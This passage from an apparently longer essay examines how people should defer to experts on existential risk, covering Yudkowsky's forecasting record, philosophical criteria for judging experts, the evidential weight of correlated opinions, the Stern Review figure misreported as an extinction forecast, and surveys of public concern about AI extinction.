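After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that his main claim, about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, needed more support than the post had given it. He thought he should have dropped the claim or presented the examples simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He said he had read old papers and mailing lists to learn the field's history, formed a poor impression of the record, and later written down the cases that first came to mind. He considered removing the example about rational choice because commenters had suggested a more charitable reading of it.

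He stood by the judgement that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two clear failures and much of the 2008 example support that. They are a reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they don't show what the right probability is.

#### The forecasts in 2026

The deadlines for the first two forecasts had passed before Garfinkel wrote, but much has happened since then that bears on the 2008 forecast. Its picture of a few people in a basement with little computing power looks even less accurate in December 2026 than it did in 2022. The leading AI systems come from large companies that spend vast sums on data centres, and their competitors are often only months behind. More than a billion people use AI, so it has clearly affected the world before any system has taken over.

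Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would help to improve itself looks better. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. This has happened over several years inside big organisations, without a jump in economic output. The sudden jump he also forecast could still come.

Other people's forecasts have failed in the opposite direction. The tournament's participants, for example, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. A reader would have been wrong to take Garfinkel's list as a reason to expect slow progress.

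### Whether the criteria require expertise

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that all Goldman's criteria are relevant and that people already use them. He denies that they can help someone who really doesn't know whom to trust, because applying them well takes expertise the novice lacks.

In a long-running dispute, each side has skilled debaters and people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, who helped cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Each side also accuses the other of being swayed by money or following the crowd. Scientists constantly rely on one another, and only someone who knows a field well can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. An outsider who asks other people to judge the experts must then decide which judges to trust.

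Even track records can mislead. When new brake pads work, the mechanic has shown he can fit them, but the car may not have needed them. Similarly, if governments spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe and none occurs, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the people who called for the spending were right or raised a false alarm.

Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgement on a field other than their own, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who chooses between two experts does much the same thing with less training. He thinks people actually use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts Oxford will count Bostrom's former post there in his favour, while someone who distrusts effective altruism will hold the movement's funding against him. Both are checking credentials and interests, but they come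 to opposite conclusions. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than teach them better criteria.

Anderson is more optimistic. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whether a scientist has relevant expertise, is honest and responds to criticism. In one of her examples, a critic of evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of them leading from four-legged land animals to whales, and the critic repeats the original claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

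She also tests her criteria on global warming. A simple search turned up Wikipedia articles that led to a survey of the scientific literature. Of the papers surveyed, 75 per cent endorsed or took for granted that people are changing the climate, 25 per cent took no position on recent change, and none rejected the idea.

The fossil example also shows where the method stops working. Anderson says that if the critic had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have been false but would still have had the form of a rational answer. A novice could not have faulted it on form alone. Levy's sophisticated dissenters also give answers that have this form, and so do honest experts on both sides of the debate about AI.

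Still, Levy's argument doesn't cover everything a novice might do. He concedes that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, so they can help a novice dismiss the crudest claims. He also says that if a record were easy for outsiders to understand, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. Garfinkel's post is a counterexample. Yudkowsky's forecasts of 1999 and 2001 were public and easy to score, but Garfinkel found that newer members of the community tended not to know about the weaker parts of his record. Readers don't need expertise to see that nanotechnology did not cause extinction by 2010. They do have to trust Garfinkel to have chosen fair examples, and Levy's description is accurate about that part.

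Anderson's criteria work best where experts have reached a consensus. Until they do, she says, laypeople should suspend judgement. Applied to the probability of an AI catastrophe, her advice is therefore closer to Levy's pessimism than one might expect, since neither gives novices a way to choose between experts who disagree.

### Whether existential risk has experts

Comparing two people can show which is better placed to answer a question, but both may still be badly placed. Goldman argues that an expert must be better informed than most people, but must also possess "a substantial body of truths" about the subject and be able to use it to answer new questions.

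In *Experts*, Grundmann illustrates the difference with two historical figures. Ptolemy was an expert on astronomy in his time, although he didn't know that the Earth goes round the Sun. Franz Gall, who claimed to read people's personalities from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert on personality. He had studied skulls far more than his contemporaries, but the shape of a skull doesn't reveal personality.

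The case against deferring to experts on existential risk is that, like Gall, they may have years of study but no evidence that it makes their estimates accurate. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so most of them must be far from the truth.

Defenders can reply that the subject contains many other questions. Researchers know a good deal about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, how long mammal species last and what past pandemics did. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", for someone who knows the evidence and the main arguments on a question but may be wrong about the answer. Ord, Yudkowsky and Thorstad all qualify in this sense. The philosopher David Coady rejects the minimum standard, so that knowing more than most people would be enough. Grundmann objects that an expert could then be wrong more often than right, and a novice would have no reason to defer to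 them.

Grundmann's objection seems right if the purpose of calling someone an expert is to decide whether to believe them. But he also says that expertise is always limited to particular domains, so one answer need not cover the whole field. Existential risk has experts on asteroids, pathogens and the workings of present-day AI systems, but it has experts on the total probability of catastrophe only in Goldman's weaker sense. Experts in this sense can tell a novice which arguments exist, which objections people have raised and where evidence is lacking, and the novice can often check those answers by reading the works they name.

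## Does agreement count as evidence when people defer to one another?

Goldman makes the point about independent majorities precise by imagining a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has already counted the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it again from a thousand followers. This is true even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they are right and wrong about the same things.

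The proof uses odds. Let H be a claim that two experts, X and Y, both believe. By Bayes's theorem, a listener should multiply their odds on H by how much more likely these opinions are if H is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × [P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The last bracket contains everything that Y adds. It equals 1 if Y always copies X (1 ÷ 1), and also if Y copies X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X is right (0.8 ÷ 0.8), so in both cases Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y adds evidence only if Y was more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false.

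Suppose a listener starts at even odds and hears from five people, each twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. If they judged independently, the odds become

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1

or 97 per cent. If one of them judged and the other four copied, the odds are 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. "Independently" doesn't mean that the five rarely agree. Reliable people often agree because they are often right. It means that they have no tendency to agree beyond that.

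Many real cases fall between independent judgment and pure deference. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but has a 50 per cent chance of finding a mistake if there is one. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, Beth is right five times in six, and Chad never changes a correct answer. Beth's answer alone gives odds of 5 to 1 that it is right. Chad's agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1, because he would have agreed with only half of Beth's wrong answers. Agreement from a second student as good as Beth, working alone, would have raised them to 25 to 1. If Chad looks over Beth's answers but never changes any, the odds stay at 5 to 1.

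People's judgements can also depend on one another without copying. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody misapplies. One other person uses head movements, which work equally well. If the millions say "male" and the one says "female", the chicken is equally likely to be either, even though the millions may never have met. Barnett tests for dependence by asking whether a listener could have predicted the agreement.

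By the same test, people who weigh up everyone else's views can be the most accurate in a group and still add no evidence. If Dawn asks three friends who judge independently and are each right five times in six, and sides with the majority, she will be right 93 per cent of the time. She is the best person in the group to ask, but her answer adds nothing for anyone who has already heard the other three. Someone who has carefully combined all the published estimates of existential risk may likewise give the best single figure, but it would be a mistake to count that figure as an additional estimate.

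### Followers who choose well

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that an opinion adds no evidence when it depends wholly on someone else's. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reason with the example of a weather forecaster in Porto Alegre. If the forecaster's followers are good at judging forecasters, their trust is evidence that this one is competent, even if they are bad at predicting the weather themselves.

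An invented example shows how much evidence followers could add. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90 per cent of the time, or useless, and right half the time. A forecast of rain moves a listener from even odds to 2.3 to 1. A follower trusts good forecasters 80 per cent of the time and useless ones 20 per cent of the time. Learning that this person has adopted the forecast raises the odds to 4.6 to 1, and a second such follower who judged the forecaster separately raises them to 7.1 to 1. No number of followers can raise the odds above 9 to 1, because they are evidence only that the forecaster is good, and good forecasters are wrong one time in ten.

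Coady is right that a follower's agreement can add evidence. His example also satisfies Goldman's condition, because discerning followers choose good forecasters and so agree with true forecasts more often than with false ones. The example refutes the claim that dependent opinions are worthless, but it doesn't refute Goldman's formula.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive and applies it to climate change. Most climate scientists rely on colleagues for most results, but they can recognise good work in their field, so their agreement is still strong evidence. Followers of extinction-risk estimators are in a weaker position because they have no record of past successes to judge by. If they would trust a good estimator 55 per cent of the time and a useless one 45 per cent of the time, the first follower raises the odds only from 2.3:1 to 2.6:1.

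### How much partly dependent opinions are worth

For numerical estimates, statisticians have a simple measure of partial dependence. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. If one person's error has a variance of σ², the error of the group's average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

An average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

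m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Twenty opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones, and so are a thousand. The limit is 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives it for panels of AI models that judge the same answers. Unanimity can therefore be badly misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. All 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million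 if they are independent, but on about one in 66 if the scores behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5.

The same formula applies to Goldman's guru. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) expresses an opinion leader's influence as a correlation. In the simplest case, everyone is equally accurate, and each person copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. The correlation between two followers is then π², because their errors are linked only when both copy. If twenty people each copy the leader with probability 0.7, the correlation is 0.49, and their agreement provides about as much evidence as that of two independent people.

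Professionals' errors are often highly correlated. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a survey of American economic forecasters that goes back to 1968 and has had about 40 participants since 1990. Averaging many forecasts reduced the mean squared error to about 80 per cent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60 per cent for inflation, and most of the gain came from the first five to ten forecasters. Those percentages are the correlations in the formula, so forty economists are worth about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.6 on inflation. They needn't have copied one another, since an unforeseen oil shock or pandemic makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

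The formula applies to correlations between errors, which differ from correlations between opinions. Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 among managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, and correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in studies of sports forecasters. Forecasters agree partly because they are right about the same things, and partly for reasons such as similar training and shared data.

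Talking to colleagues doesn't always make a consensus weaker evidence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that people who influence each other agree more often, but that this alone doesn't show whether they agree more on truths or on falsehoods. Suppose discussion raises the chance of agreeing on a true claim from 50 to 80 per cent, and on a false one from 10 to 12 per cent. A consensus is then stronger evidence than before, because it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 6.7 instead of 5. Wright thinks experts should judge for themselves mainly because a group then brings more kinds of criticism to a claim. This benefit depends on the experts differing, since identical experts working separately would all make the same check.

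### Newberry's list of estimates

Newberry needed to know how likely humanity is to destroy itself, and listed six estimates. He concluded that there is "broad agreement" on a 1 to 20 per cent risk of extinction in the next century, with experts favouring the upper end.

| Source | Estimate | Period | Connection to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | 30% | 500 years | Bostrom's 2002 paper cites his book |
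| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Long term | Directed the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | About 17% | A century | Worked at Bostrom's institute |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | About 50% | Long term | The same person |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% (median) | To 2100 | Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg reported the survey |
| Metaculus, 2021 | 1% (median) | To 2100 | Over 700 forecasts on a public website |

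Six figures come from five sources, and three of those sources are connected to one institute in Oxford. Ord didn't simply copy Bostrom, since he worked out a separate estimate for each danger, and the people at the conference had opinions of their own. But Ord had worked alongside Bostrom for years, and the conference attracted people who already took such risks seriously. If the errors of the three Oxford sources have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 1.5 independent judgements. The 0.5 is a guess, since nobody can measure the errors in these estimates. Adding Leslie and Metaculus brings the total to 3.5 at most, because it is generous to count Leslie as fully separate or to assume that Metaculus users hadn't read Bostrom.

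So about three judgements remain, and they don't all answer the same question. Only Ord's 17 per cent, the conference's 19 per cent and Metaculus's 1 per cent concern roughly the next century, and Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that people survive. The two high figures come from the same Oxford circle, while Metaculus's, from outside it, is 17 to 19 times lower. Leslie's 30 per cent over 500 years works out at 7 per cent per century if the risk is constant, which is between the high figures and the low one. The range of 1 to 20 per cent covers all of these figures, but calling it agreement hides a large dispute. The claim that experts favour the upper end depends almost entirely on the Oxford group. The medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament were much lower, at 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters.

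Ord and Sandberg both commented on a draft of Newberry's report. This is normal academic practice, and both were well qualified to help. But neither was an outsider who might have asked how independent the estimates were.

### The argument within effective altruism

Effective altruists have publicly worried about this problem for years, and *Epistemic deference* lists dozens of their posts. In October 2017, Gregory Lewis published "In defence of epistemic modesty", and about two weeks later Yudkowsky published "Against Modest Epistemology". John Halstead's "Deference for Bayesians" followed in 2021, and Trammell's "Ingroup Deference" in 2023.

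*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) applies the worry to forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level. Clarke suspected that few people who quote such forecasts have worked them out themselves. If so, everyone may be adjusting to everyone else's views as if those views were independent, when all the knowledge comes from the same ten or so people. One result would be overconfidence, for the reason Goldman's formula gives.

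The only survey data on this come from October 2022, when 91 users of two online forums named the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. The most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the subject. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers thought Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky relied on similar assumptions, and counted them as a single source in one version of the results.

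This fits Clarke's suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Anyone could answer the survey, and people who had formed their own views may have been more likely to respond. Some may also have named themselves as a source because it sounds better. The survey had no question about how much weight people gave each source, so it can't show what share got their views from others.

Those who think effective altruists defer too much say the community's central questions are about ethics and the far future, where experienced people have no great advantage over a thoughtful student. They add that newcomers overestimate how carefully the large organisations have compared different causes. Others reply that people generally give too much weight to their own opinions, and that many critics repeat objections that others have already examined at length. Some doubt that effective altruists defer more than, say,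 law students, and suggest they may just admit it more often.

Examples have not settled the matter. One critic of deference pointed to two organisations that seemed extremely valuable even though experienced people had advised against them. One was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that gave large sums to the movement's causes. It collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud.

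### Reporting an independent impression

The community's main remedy is for people to state their *independent impression*, which is what they would believe on the arguments alone, separately from their final view, which also takes other people's opinions into account. They act on the final view, but others can count the independent impressions without counting anyone's opinion twice.

Suppose Alice thinks the risk of some catastrophe is 10 per cent. Ben's own impression is 1 per cent, but he averages it with Alice's figure and announces 5.5 per cent. Carla's own impression is also 1 per cent, and she averages it with the two figures she has heard, also getting 5.5 per cent. A newcomer who averages the three announced figures gets 7 per cent, while the average of the three impressions is 4 per cent. The newcomer's figure is higher because it includes Alice's opinion three times, once directly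 and twice through Ben and Carla.

The order in which people speak can matter even more. Coady draws on economists' work on *information cascades*, in which people follow those who chose before them, so their choices don't reveal their own evidence. Suppose a hundred people each have a private clue that is right two times in three, and they announce their choices in turn. If the first two clues both favour A, the third person will choose A even with a clue for B, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. All one hundred choose A, but a listener has learned only two clues, which give odds of 4 to 1 that A is right, so one such cascade in five is wrong. If people had announced their clues instead, the listener would almost certainly have found the right answer. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment that found a similar effect in real crowds. People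 who could see each other's predictions became more alike and sometimes less accurate as a group.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests what people might say if they haven't formed an impression. They could say that they put their own numbers into someone else's model after half an hour's thought, or that they have no independent view and don't know whom to trust.

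Critics doubt that people can keep their own impressions separate for long from the views they reach by deferring to others. One forum user admitted that other people's dates for advanced AI had influenced even the views that felt like their own, including dates from forecasts whose methods they would not otherwise have rated highly. An impression influenced in this way is worse than a view openly borrowed from someone else, because listeners will count it as new evidence. Asking for impressions may also pressure people to have one, or to favour reasons that are easy to write down over experience that is hard to explain.

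Impressions can also mislead people who simply average them. Suppose two people both start at odds of 1 to 6 on a claim. One finds evidence that raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the other finds separate evidence that raises them to 1 to 2. A compromise would make the first person less confident. But the evidence multiplied the odds by 12 in one case and by 3 in the other, so together it should raise them to

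1/6 × 12 × 3 = 6 to 1

To see this, the two have to say where they started and what they found, and a bare impression contains neither.

### Deference as a division of labour

The best defence of deference is that people in a community have different jobs. A funder choosing between projects needs the most accurate estimate, so they should use everyone's evidence. A researcher looking for a new approach does better to ignore the consensus for a while, because a hundred people who follow the same promising idea will miss the others. Forecasters whom others rely on have to be accurate and say how much of their view comes from other people.

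The defenders also distinguish believing a claim from working on the assumption that it is true. An employee can help carry out a plan based on AI arriving by 2035 while privately expecting it later, and large projects need this kind of cooperation. Problems arise when employees come to believe the assumption, perhaps because their manager seems well informed or because colleagues expect them to, and then repeat it to outsiders as their own opinion.

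Deference is easier to defend when people acknowledge it. If ninety people say they are following ten others, a listener can count ten opinions and ask how independent those are. Shlegeris suggests that people mark the beliefs they have borrowed, and acknowledging deference in this way also makes it easier to correct. Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for AI that would transform the world at around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040. Anyone who had noted that the date was hers could change it as soon as they heard about her revision.

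## What does reliance on expert figures do to public understanding?

Most people hear about existential risk from the news, several steps away from whoever produced the numbers. They usually see a *headline number*, the single figure an estimate becomes known for, without its assumptions. In 2016, for example, several publications told their readers that human extinction was more likely to kill them than a car crash. The figure came from a British government report on climate change, which had not tried to estimate the risk of extinction.

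### How an assumption became a forecast

The economist Nicholas Stern wrote the report, the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change, in 2006. Anyone who compares the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage avoided later has to decide how much the later damage counts. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people merely because they will live later, but accepted that they might never live at all if humanity died out first. The calculation therefore needed a yearly chance of extinction, and Stern assumed 0.1 per cent. The chance that humanity survives a century is then

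0.999^100 = 0.905

so a benefit in a hundred years counts for about 90 per cent of the same benefit today. The remaining 9.5 per cent is the chance of extinction within the century. As a forecast this would be startling, since the same rate gives humanity one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. But Stern was deciding how much weight to give future people, which is partly a moral question, and needed some rate above zero to keep the total from becoming infinite.

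Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used the figure in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced how the report presented it. The report's text said that Stern had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, which was true in a sense but hid that the suggestion was hypothetical. Elsewhere the report made clear that nobody can estimate this risk reliably. But a full-page quotation in it called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a road accident.

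On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic published Robinson Meyer's (2016) *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*. Its subtitle gave the comparison without the "if", and its text put the chance of extinction within a century at 9.5 per cent. Five days later, Geier (2016) repeated the comparison in Fortune, in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*. On the technology site Slashdot, HughPickens.com's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* credited the 0.1 per cent to the foundation that had published the Oxford report and described it as the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war, although Stern's figure was for causes other than climate change. *Apocalypse soon?*, a column in The Irish Times that year, presented the 9.5 per cent as the Oxford authors' own calculation.

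A mathematician explained the mistake on the blogging site Tumblr. The Oxford authors soon published a note accepting and linking to the main criticism, and The Atlantic corrected its article at their request. The correction introduced a new error by giving Stern's assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, which is ten times too high and would mean a 63 per cent chance within a century. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, told readers of a bioethics site about the authors' retreat.

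Some writers knew that the figure was an assumption but kept the conclusion anyway. VICE's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained* says that Stern "stipulates" the 0.1 per cent, but still concludes that an existential catastrophe is likelier to kill a person than a car accident. The article does cite other figures, including the 19 per cent from the 2008 Oxford conference and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that civilisation will survive the century. Rees's estimate doesn't support the comparison, because civilisation could collapse without everyone dying.

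To find the original mistake, a reader had to open the Stern Review and see what the 0.1 per cent was for, which took no expertise in extinction. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed it. *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (2016) correctly objected that the Atlantic article compared a risk over 100 years with a risk over a lifetime, which is shorter, but correcting this makes little difference. An American's 1 in 120 chance of dying in a crash covers about 78 years, and over that period Stern's rate gives 7.5 per cent instead of 9.5, which is still nine times the risk of a fatal crash.

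Sandman says that modelling assumptions often get treated as forecasts. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fed assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program, which returned between 2 million and 7.4 million deaths. Many news outlets reported this as the number of people the agency expected bird flu to kill.

### What surveys of the public measure

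In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare three groups who responded to the same sentence:

| Group | Date | People | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
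| American voters (YouGov poll) | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience before a talk at Harvard | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think. The gap between the voters and the undergraduates is harder to explain, since the wording was identical. The three surveys were done on different dates and with different populations, so they can't show whether opinion has changed.

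Agreement with the statement also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent could agree that it deserves the same attention as nuclear war. Nearly everyone in the Harvard audience agreed with the statement, but 43 per cent of the audience put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control below 40 per cent. A newspaper that reported the YouGov result as "70 per cent of Americans fear extinction by AI" would make much the same mistake as the headlines of 2016.

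Answers to questions about probability can be hard to compare. The Harvard survey adapted a question that 1,321 AI researchers had answered in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent. The audience's median before the talk was about 50 per cent, but the organisers had asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, which probably raised the answers. The audience also chose from seven ranges, while the researchers had written in their own numbers.

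The survey's lowest range was "under 5 per cent". The Forecasting Research Institute's two medians from college graduates, 2 per cent and 1 in 30 million, would both have fallen in that range, and the analysis would have counted each as 2.5 per cent. A survey with these ranges can distinguish worried people from very worried ones, but it can't distinguish people with mild doubts from people who are nearly certain that nothing will happen.

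Sandman offers a reason why such answers might be unstable. People find it hard to keep in mind both that a risk is "awful", which is a reason to take precautions, and that it is "unlikely", which is a reason not to worry, so they tend to concentrate on one and play down the other. They may also treat an extremely small probability as zero. This is a practitioner's account and not a test of the survey results, but it is consistent with how much the answers depend on the choice of scale.

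### Arguments and endorsements

The Harvard talk shows how quickly people can change their estimates. Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute and co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the 180 or so people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, but the change varied with how much they already knew:

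| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew only a little also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that the talk gave people a greater sense of clarity. That may be so, but beginners' confidence often grows faster than their accuracy.

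The surveys had no control group, but little else could have changed people's minds within an hour, so the event probably caused most of the shift. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even on an anonymous form, and the second survey came too soon to show whether the effect lasted. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten and could easily be chance.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a different survey, found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about these ideas may have made the others more worried, or people who were already worried may have been more inclined to read about them. In the Harvard audience, people's estimates before the talk did not clearly differ with familiarity.

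Neither survey separates the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it. The Harvard audience heard reasons, but from a published author at a famous university. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people to read a one-sentence warning with its signatories' names, the same warning without names, or a set of reasons without names. The difference between the first two groups' responses would be the effect of the endorsement.

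Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) write in *Non experts* that nobody had yet produced a systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts. They turn instead to Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages in general. People consider whether a claim fits what they already believe and whether the arguments for it are good. They also consider whether the speaker had access to the facts, has been right before, has a reason to take care, and has the majority on their side. These habits resemble Goldman's tests for experts, so most audiences probably respond both to the arguments and to who makes them.

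People differ in how well they judge arguments and how well they judge the experts who make them, so an expert who can send only one message faces a dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short warning with famous signatories convinces 70 per cent of the people who go mainly by names and 20 per cent of those who go mainly by reasons. A long explanation convinces 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. If six in ten people go by names, the warning convinces 50 per cent of the audience and the explanation 48 per cent. If only four in ten do, the warning convinces 40 per cent and the explanation 52 per cent.

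Research on other subjects gives some reason to include the other side's case. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, by the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), describes a German study of how scientists talk about disputed questions such as closing schools or shooting wolves near homes. Scientists were more credible when they gave their view and evidence but acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree than when they took an authoritative tone, especially to the people who were most sceptical politically. Another study found that such messages could make people with firm views on subjects such as face masks more open to the speaker. Scientists can measure whether masks work, however, so these results may not carry over to the probability of extinction.

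### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps. In one version, warnings of extinction make AI seem more powerful and so attract investment. This supports the complaint only if the warnings caused the investment and the investment reduced efforts against present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the pace of development then made people worry more about extinction.

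Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk distract individuals from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who saw such stories became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

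It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because parliaments have limited time for debate and foundations have limited money, even if voters and donors can worry about many things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can hide documented social and environmental harms. Researchers would have to study budgets and legislation as well as opinions to find out whether this happens.

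### Whose values are in the numbers

A headline number can also contain a moral judgement that its readers haven't noticed. Cremer and Kemp make this criticism of much of the research on existential risk. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three views: that a future with more happy lives is better, that moving beyond present forms of human life is valuable, and that the effects of our actions on the distant future often matter most.

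Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach technological maturity. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this strange. Someone who reads that the chance of "existential catastrophe" is one in six would probably not guess that the term could cover such a society.

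They give several reasons to think that few people share the outlook. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men, and the typical respondent was in their early thirties. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors fund much of their work. These researchers also influence policy. As prime minister, Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work, and a think tank passes the field's advice to the British government.

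Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct. They argue that because nobody knows which view is correct, it is dangerous to let a small group decide which risks everyone should run.

This criticism doesn't apply to some of the field's numbers. People can use the forecasting tournament's definition of extinction, a population below 5,000, whatever they think of utilitarianism. The criticism applies more to Ord's estimate of one in six, because it includes the loss of humanity's potential and readers may disagree about what that potential is.

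A defender can also reply that people don't need to accept the whole outlook to worry about extinction. Cremer and Kemp grant that other moral theories give reasons to prevent it, such as duties to later generations, but deny that those theories support putting the distant future first. An official who counted only present citizens' lives would not arrive at Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives or share his priorities, but could still justify a good deal of spending using the superforecasters' probabilities.

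Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from what would be bad about them, and they want many more people to have a say on the moral question. They don't propose asking a representative sample of the public how likely an asteroid impact is, which would make no sense. Their proposal seems right in principle, although the two questions are not always easy to separate. Stern's 0.1 per cent was both a guess about the world and part of a moral argument, and the journalists who quoted it left out the moral argument.

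### When there is no time for reasons

Explaining an argument takes time, and in an emergency people may be better off trusting a warning. During the first months of a pandemic, few people can learn enough epidemiology to judge the advice they get. Rejecting the experts' view can also lead to deaths when the evidence is already settled. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, citing scientific papers as evidence that it was dangerous. The sociologist Harry Collins told Time that by then such papers were rare and mostly out of date. Anyone who could search a medical database could have seen that the scientific dispute was over.

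One advantage of the 2023 statement's short warning is that it contains no probability to misquote, although Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* misdates the statement to 2024. Critics can fairly object that the statement also gives no reasons for its warning.

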